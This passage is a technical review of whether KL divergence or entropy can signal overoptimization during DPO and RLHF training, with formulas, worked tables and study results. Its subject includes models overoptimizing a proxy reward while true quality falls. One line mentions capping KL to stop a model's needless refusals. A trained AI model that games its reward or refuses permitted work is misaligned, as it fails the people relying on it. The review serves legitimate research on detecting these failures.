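KL divergence is the cross-entropy to the reference model minus the trained model's own entropy, so changes in the two can partly cancel. Suppose the reference model gives four answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Training could change them in several ways (all values are in nats):

| Model | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
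|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Narrow | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Broad | 0.29 and three at about 0.24 | 1.74 | 1.38 | 0.36 |
| Swapped | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.11 | 0.94 | 1.17 |

The narrow and broad models have the same KL divergence, although the narrow model has lost all its variety and the broad model has gained some. Entropy distinguishes these two, but it doesn't distinguish the swapped model from the reference, because they are equally varied even though their most likely answers differ.

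Neither KL divergence nor entropy measures quality. If the first answer is the only good one, the narrow model is better than the reference and the broad one is worse, and the reverse is true if the first answer is the only bad one. Either measure can therefore locate a peak in quality only if DPO tends to change models in a regular way, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Researchers can estimate entropy and KL divergence from the same samples with little extra work. To estimate KL divergence, they sample answers from the trained model at temperature 1.0 and average $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Averaging only the first term and reversing its sign gives an estimate of the entropy.

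### Win rates at different KL divergences

The best evidence that KL divergence signals overoptimization comes from the summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, where win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased under DPO, IPO and SLiC. Those runs used Pythia models and about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. A smaller set of runs with Gemma 2 2B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC.

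To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from research on RLHF. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ as constants fitted to the data, it is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Rafailov and colleagues used the win rate for $R$ instead of the original gold-standard score, and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the data support a rough hump shape more than this particular formula.

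Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$, so the best KL divergence is

$$D^{*} = e^{2(a/b - 1)}$$

If $a/b$ is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and if it is 2.5, the peak is at 20 nats. A developer therefore needs a good estimate of this ratio, which normally requires earlier runs that went past their own peaks. An error in the estimate has a smaller effect on the gain than on the location of the peak, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at 7.4 nats when the ratio is 2.5 would still give 91% of the maximum gain, while continuing to 20 nats when the ratio is 2 would leave 82%, so stopping too early loses less than stopping too late.

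KL divergence also rose almost steadily within each run, so it is a good measure of progress, but its curve does not show where the peak is. It can signal overoptimization only if someone sets a threshold beforehand.

Most runs that were only loosely tied to the reference model peaked in performance within the first quarter of the data. That is about 180 steps at a batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The main plots include only four intermediate checkpoints per run, so they do not locate the peaks precisely. Rafailov and colleagues do not report repeating their language-model runs with other random seeds. They did repeat a DPO run three times in a small experiment with an artificial language. The results were noisy, and different runs could put different amounts of probability on paths outside the data.

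### Why one KL limit does not suit every run

The KL at which win rate peaks depends on the model and the loss. At the same settings, the smallest Pythia model drifted much further from its reference model than the larger ones did and had lower win rates. It also began to overoptimize almost immediately, which the largest IPO model did not, so a KL limit that suited one of these two runs would have been wrong for the other.

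An earlier RLHF experiment found less dependence on size. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model, and true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both. The two results are compatible because a developer using RLHF can enlarge the policy without changing the reward model. In DPO, the same network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so a smaller model probably also has a less accurate implicit reward and should benefit less from a given amount of drift.

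Gao and colleagues nevertheless warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than this method, both to improve the model and to overoptimize it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the proxy reward score instead. They also point out that some changes to a model raise KL divergence without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly while barely raising KL.

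The same problem affects comparisons between DPO and RLHF. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments by Tang and colleagues (2024) in which methods that train on stored pairs lost more quality as KL divergence grew than methods that sample new answers during training. The relationship between KL divergence and quality also varies within the DPO family. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO with three variants at four values of beta. Its own variant, ε-DPO, had a higher peak performance than DPO and gained more performance for a given KL divergence than TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training.

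Setting beta is no substitute for measuring KL divergence, and Nguyen and colleagues explain why. Let $\rho$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Near the start of training, where $\rho$ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\rho) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

The middle term pushes the two answers apart, and the squared term restrains the model. If the answers came from the model being trained, the squared term would, on average, push in the same direction as a KL penalty. But DPO uses stored answers, so this holds only while the model is close to the reference. Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with four possible answers. At high beta, the squared term and a true KL penalty pushed in nearly the same direction. At low beta, the agreement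 fell quickly and could become negative, in which case the squared term would increase the model's KL divergence.

Their remedy gives more weight to pairs whose answers the current model is relatively likely to produce, and caps the weights. They report that this reduced overoptimization, especially when the constraint keeping the model close to the reference model was weak. The result suggests that poorly controlled drift causes some of the damage, which supports monitoring KL divergence. However, the new weights also change which pairs the model learns from, so reduced drift may not fully explain the improvement.

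Longer answers raise KL divergence too, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL divergence of 5 nats and a 200-token answer has 10. DPO often lengthens answers, so Rafailov and colleagues tested how well length alone predicted the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference. Length was a better predictor for weaker models and when beta kept the model close to its reference. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but the models still overoptimized.

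The right limit should also depend on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much true reward a model can gain from $M$ comparisons with a KL budget of $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, extra drift cannot raise the bound. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Having 100 times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 4.6 more nats.

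To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gain grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, apart from a constant, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while $\sqrt{M}$ reached only 0.803. These fits concern the size of the peak gain, so the advice on how large a KL budget to allow rests mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training policies. Their formula gives a reason to adjust a KL limit when the dataset grows, but it does not give a limit for a particular DPO run.

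### Turning points in entropy

A diversity measure that changed direction at the peak would have an advantage over KL divergence, because a developer could recognize the peak without knowing the right threshold in advance. Shi and colleagues report such a change for top-k entropy, the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens.

They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each method. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 pairs, and a private collection of more than 100,000. They recorded results every 50 steps, much more often than Rafailov and colleagues did. To measure quality, they used a reward model to compare answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and converted the difference in score into a win probability.

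With DPO and IPO, top-k entropy first rose and then fell, and Shi and colleagues write that its turning points "often coincide with those of win probability". On UltraFeedback, the runs that pushed the preferred and rejected answers furthest apart lost quality mainly after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the data. In the 35-billion-parameter runs on the private dataset, entropy dropped clearly after 500 steps in one DPO setting and one IPO setting, and win probability declined as well. In another set of IPO runs, win probability did not decline much unless entropy fell. Some 7-billion-parameter runs on the private dataset improved again when their entropy recovered.

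Their explanation can be reduced to two tokens. At first, the model strongly favours the token from the preferred answer. DPO often makes preferred answers less likely, so an alternative token gains probability and eventually takes over:

| Stage of training | Token from the preferred answer | Alternative token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
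| Late | 20% | 80% | 0.72 bits |

Entropy peaks when the two tokens are equally likely. Shi and colleagues suggest that the early rise helps because the model has more good continuations to choose from, and that the later fall is a warning because the model now favours tokens people do not want. This is a plausible reason for the two peaks to be close, but it doesn't require them to occur at the same step.

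The example also shows a problem with their proposed rule of stopping training once entropy falls below a specific threshold. Entropy is the same at the start of training as in the late stage, so a threshold high enough to stop the late model would also have stopped the run at the start. A rule based on how far entropy has fallen from its highest value so far would avoid this, but it could respond to noise and would always respond somewhat after the peak.

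Distinct n-grams across prompts, corrected for length, gave no such warning in the same experiments, because they kept rising after quality had begun to fall. Shi and colleagues think the outputs were still becoming more varied, but with irrelevant or nonsensical words. Quality also declined in the hinge-loss runs, where top-k entropy kept rising and only the falling top-k mass gave a warning. Whether entropy, the best-supported diversity signal, reveals overoptimization therefore depends on the loss.

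These results also do not show that a loss of variety in whole answers signals overoptimization. Shi and colleagues did not sample repeated answers to each prompt, and they interpret the fall in entropy as a sign of too much diversity, not of collapse onto a few good answers. Studies of released models have usually found that DPO makes repeated answers more alike, whereas top-k entropy rose early in these runs. The choice of prefixes could explain the difference, since entropy measured on stored answers can rise while the model's own answers become more repetitive.

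The evidence for the turning points is also informal. Shi and colleagues say only that these "often" match. They do not report how many runs had matching turning points, how many steps separated them, or how much quality a developer would lose by stopping at the entropy peak. They also do not report KL divergence from the reference model, so their curves cannot show that entropy is the better signal of overoptimization.

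However, Shi and colleagues do report a measure related to KL, the average log-likelihood of preferred answers. In both model sizes, its relationship with win probability was curved, and a quadratic fit reduced the error by about 25% compared with a straight line. The best results tended to come at intermediate likelihoods. A fall in this likelihood approximates the forward KL divergence if the preferred answers resemble samples from the reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump when they plotted win rates against that quantity. The approximation is less reliable for the Command R models, because Shi and colleagues started from finished instruction-tuned models and do not describe training them on the preferred answers first. Still, their runs probably contain both a hump in quality as the model drifts and a turn in entropy near the peak. They could have tested whether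 drift or entropy located the peak more accurately just by analyzing the same checkpoints again.

### Experiments that change the KL penalty

Experiments with the KL penalty in methods other than DPO show that diversity does not always fall as KL divergence rises, so it may matter which one a developer watches.

*SuperHF* (2023) tested a method that replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training. Without a KL penalty, a LLaMA model achieved the highest rewards but gave very similar answers. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, its rewards levelled off slightly lower, and the similarity among its answers stayed close to the base model's. The reward alone did not reveal the problem, but either KL divergence or a similarity score could have. The experiment does not show which would have been more accurate, because the reward was the target of training, not an independent measure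 of quality.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares RLHF at KL penalty coefficients of 0.05 and 0.075. Raising the coefficient increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. But adding a curiosity reward also increased diversity at the same coefficient, without lowering the reward model's score. The coefficient alone therefore does not determine how varied the outputs will be, even within one training method. The paper's comparison did not use measured KL divergences, so the curiosity models' divergence may also have differed.

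In the early RLHF test by Kirk and colleagues, answers to the same prompt were instead less varied under a heavier penalty. This is possible because lower KL divergence does not guarantee higher entropy. In the example with four answers, moving the broad model back to the reference reduces KL divergence from 0.36 to zero and entropy from 1.38 to 0.94. A strong enough penalty must return any model to the reference model's level of diversity, but diversity need not rise steadily as the penalty increases.

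None of these studies measured KL divergence, diversity and independent quality across many checkpoints and then tested whether KL divergence or diversity better predicted the peak. The claim that diversity is the better signal therefore rests on turning points from one set of experiments, while the claim for KL divergence rests on humps from another. The two sets used different models, datasets and judges, so comparing their results can't show which signal is better.

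### Reading the signals during a run

Developers already use both kinds of signal for narrower purposes. Janiak and colleagues, for example, capped KL divergence during PPO to prevent needless refusals. They found the limit by observing the model's behaviour, and it applied to one model and one type of failure.

A sudden acceleration in KL divergence can be informative even when nobody knows how much divergence is too much. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search over training settings that abandons a run if KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row. It also abandons runs whose training reward falls quickly or stays at zero. The thresholds are deliberately strict so that the search does not discard promising runs. The KL rule is meant to detect unstable training and would not catch a run that drifts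 slowly past its peak.

The most specific rule for entropy comes from RLVR. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) flags a run that has lost more than half of its token entropy between steps 10 and 150. A model given 5.8 epochs of SFT lost 64% of its entropy in that period, 2.7 times the loss of a model given one epoch. Stopping a flagged run at step 150 instead of step 400 saves 62.5% of the computation. Because the rule measures the fall relative to the run's own starting point, it doesn't need one absolute threshold for all models, but the cutoff of one half would need retesting for DPO, where entropy may rise first.

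The same paper proposes checking entropy before reinforcement learning begins and treating a low value as a risk. It limits this check to cases where entropy is low because the model concentrates probability on plausible correct continuations. This limitation would also matter for DPO, since a model can also have low entropy because it repeats a bad answer.

Developers who use on-policy DPO, which samples new pairs during training, can get another signal with almost no extra computation. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) tracks the gap between the average rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. If a model starts giving nearly identical answers, the best and worst of them receive nearly the same reward and the gap shrinks. The paper interprets a sharp decline in the gap as the onset of mode collapse. For PPO, it selects a checkpoint that has a high average reward and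 comes before the standard deviation of rewards drops sharply.

The gap could also shrink because all the answers have become good, even if they remain varied. And the signal does not work for ordinary DPO, because a fixed reward model gives stored answers the same scores throughout training. A developer would have to sample and score new answers at each checkpoint.

With samples from each checkpoint, a developer can also use KL divergence and entropy together. Suppose KL divergence rises by 2 nats between two checkpoints. The change in entropy shows what kind of drift took place:

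| Change in entropy | Change in cross-entropy | Likely change in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 nats | none | fewer answers, about as likely under the reference model as before |
| none | +2 nats | equally varied answers that the reference model finds less likely |
| +2 nats | +4 nats | more varied answers, many of them rare under the reference model |

For the first pattern, the developer should check for repeated answers, using embedding distance or a count of distinct answers, because the lost entropy could be in wording or in meaning. For the other two, the developer should check quality, since the new answers could be improvements or nonsense. For the last pattern, top-k mass can help show whether probability is moving to thousands of unlikely tokens. The developer should also divide total KL divergence and entropy by answer length, or report the lengths as well, because longer answers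 can raise both totals without any change per token.
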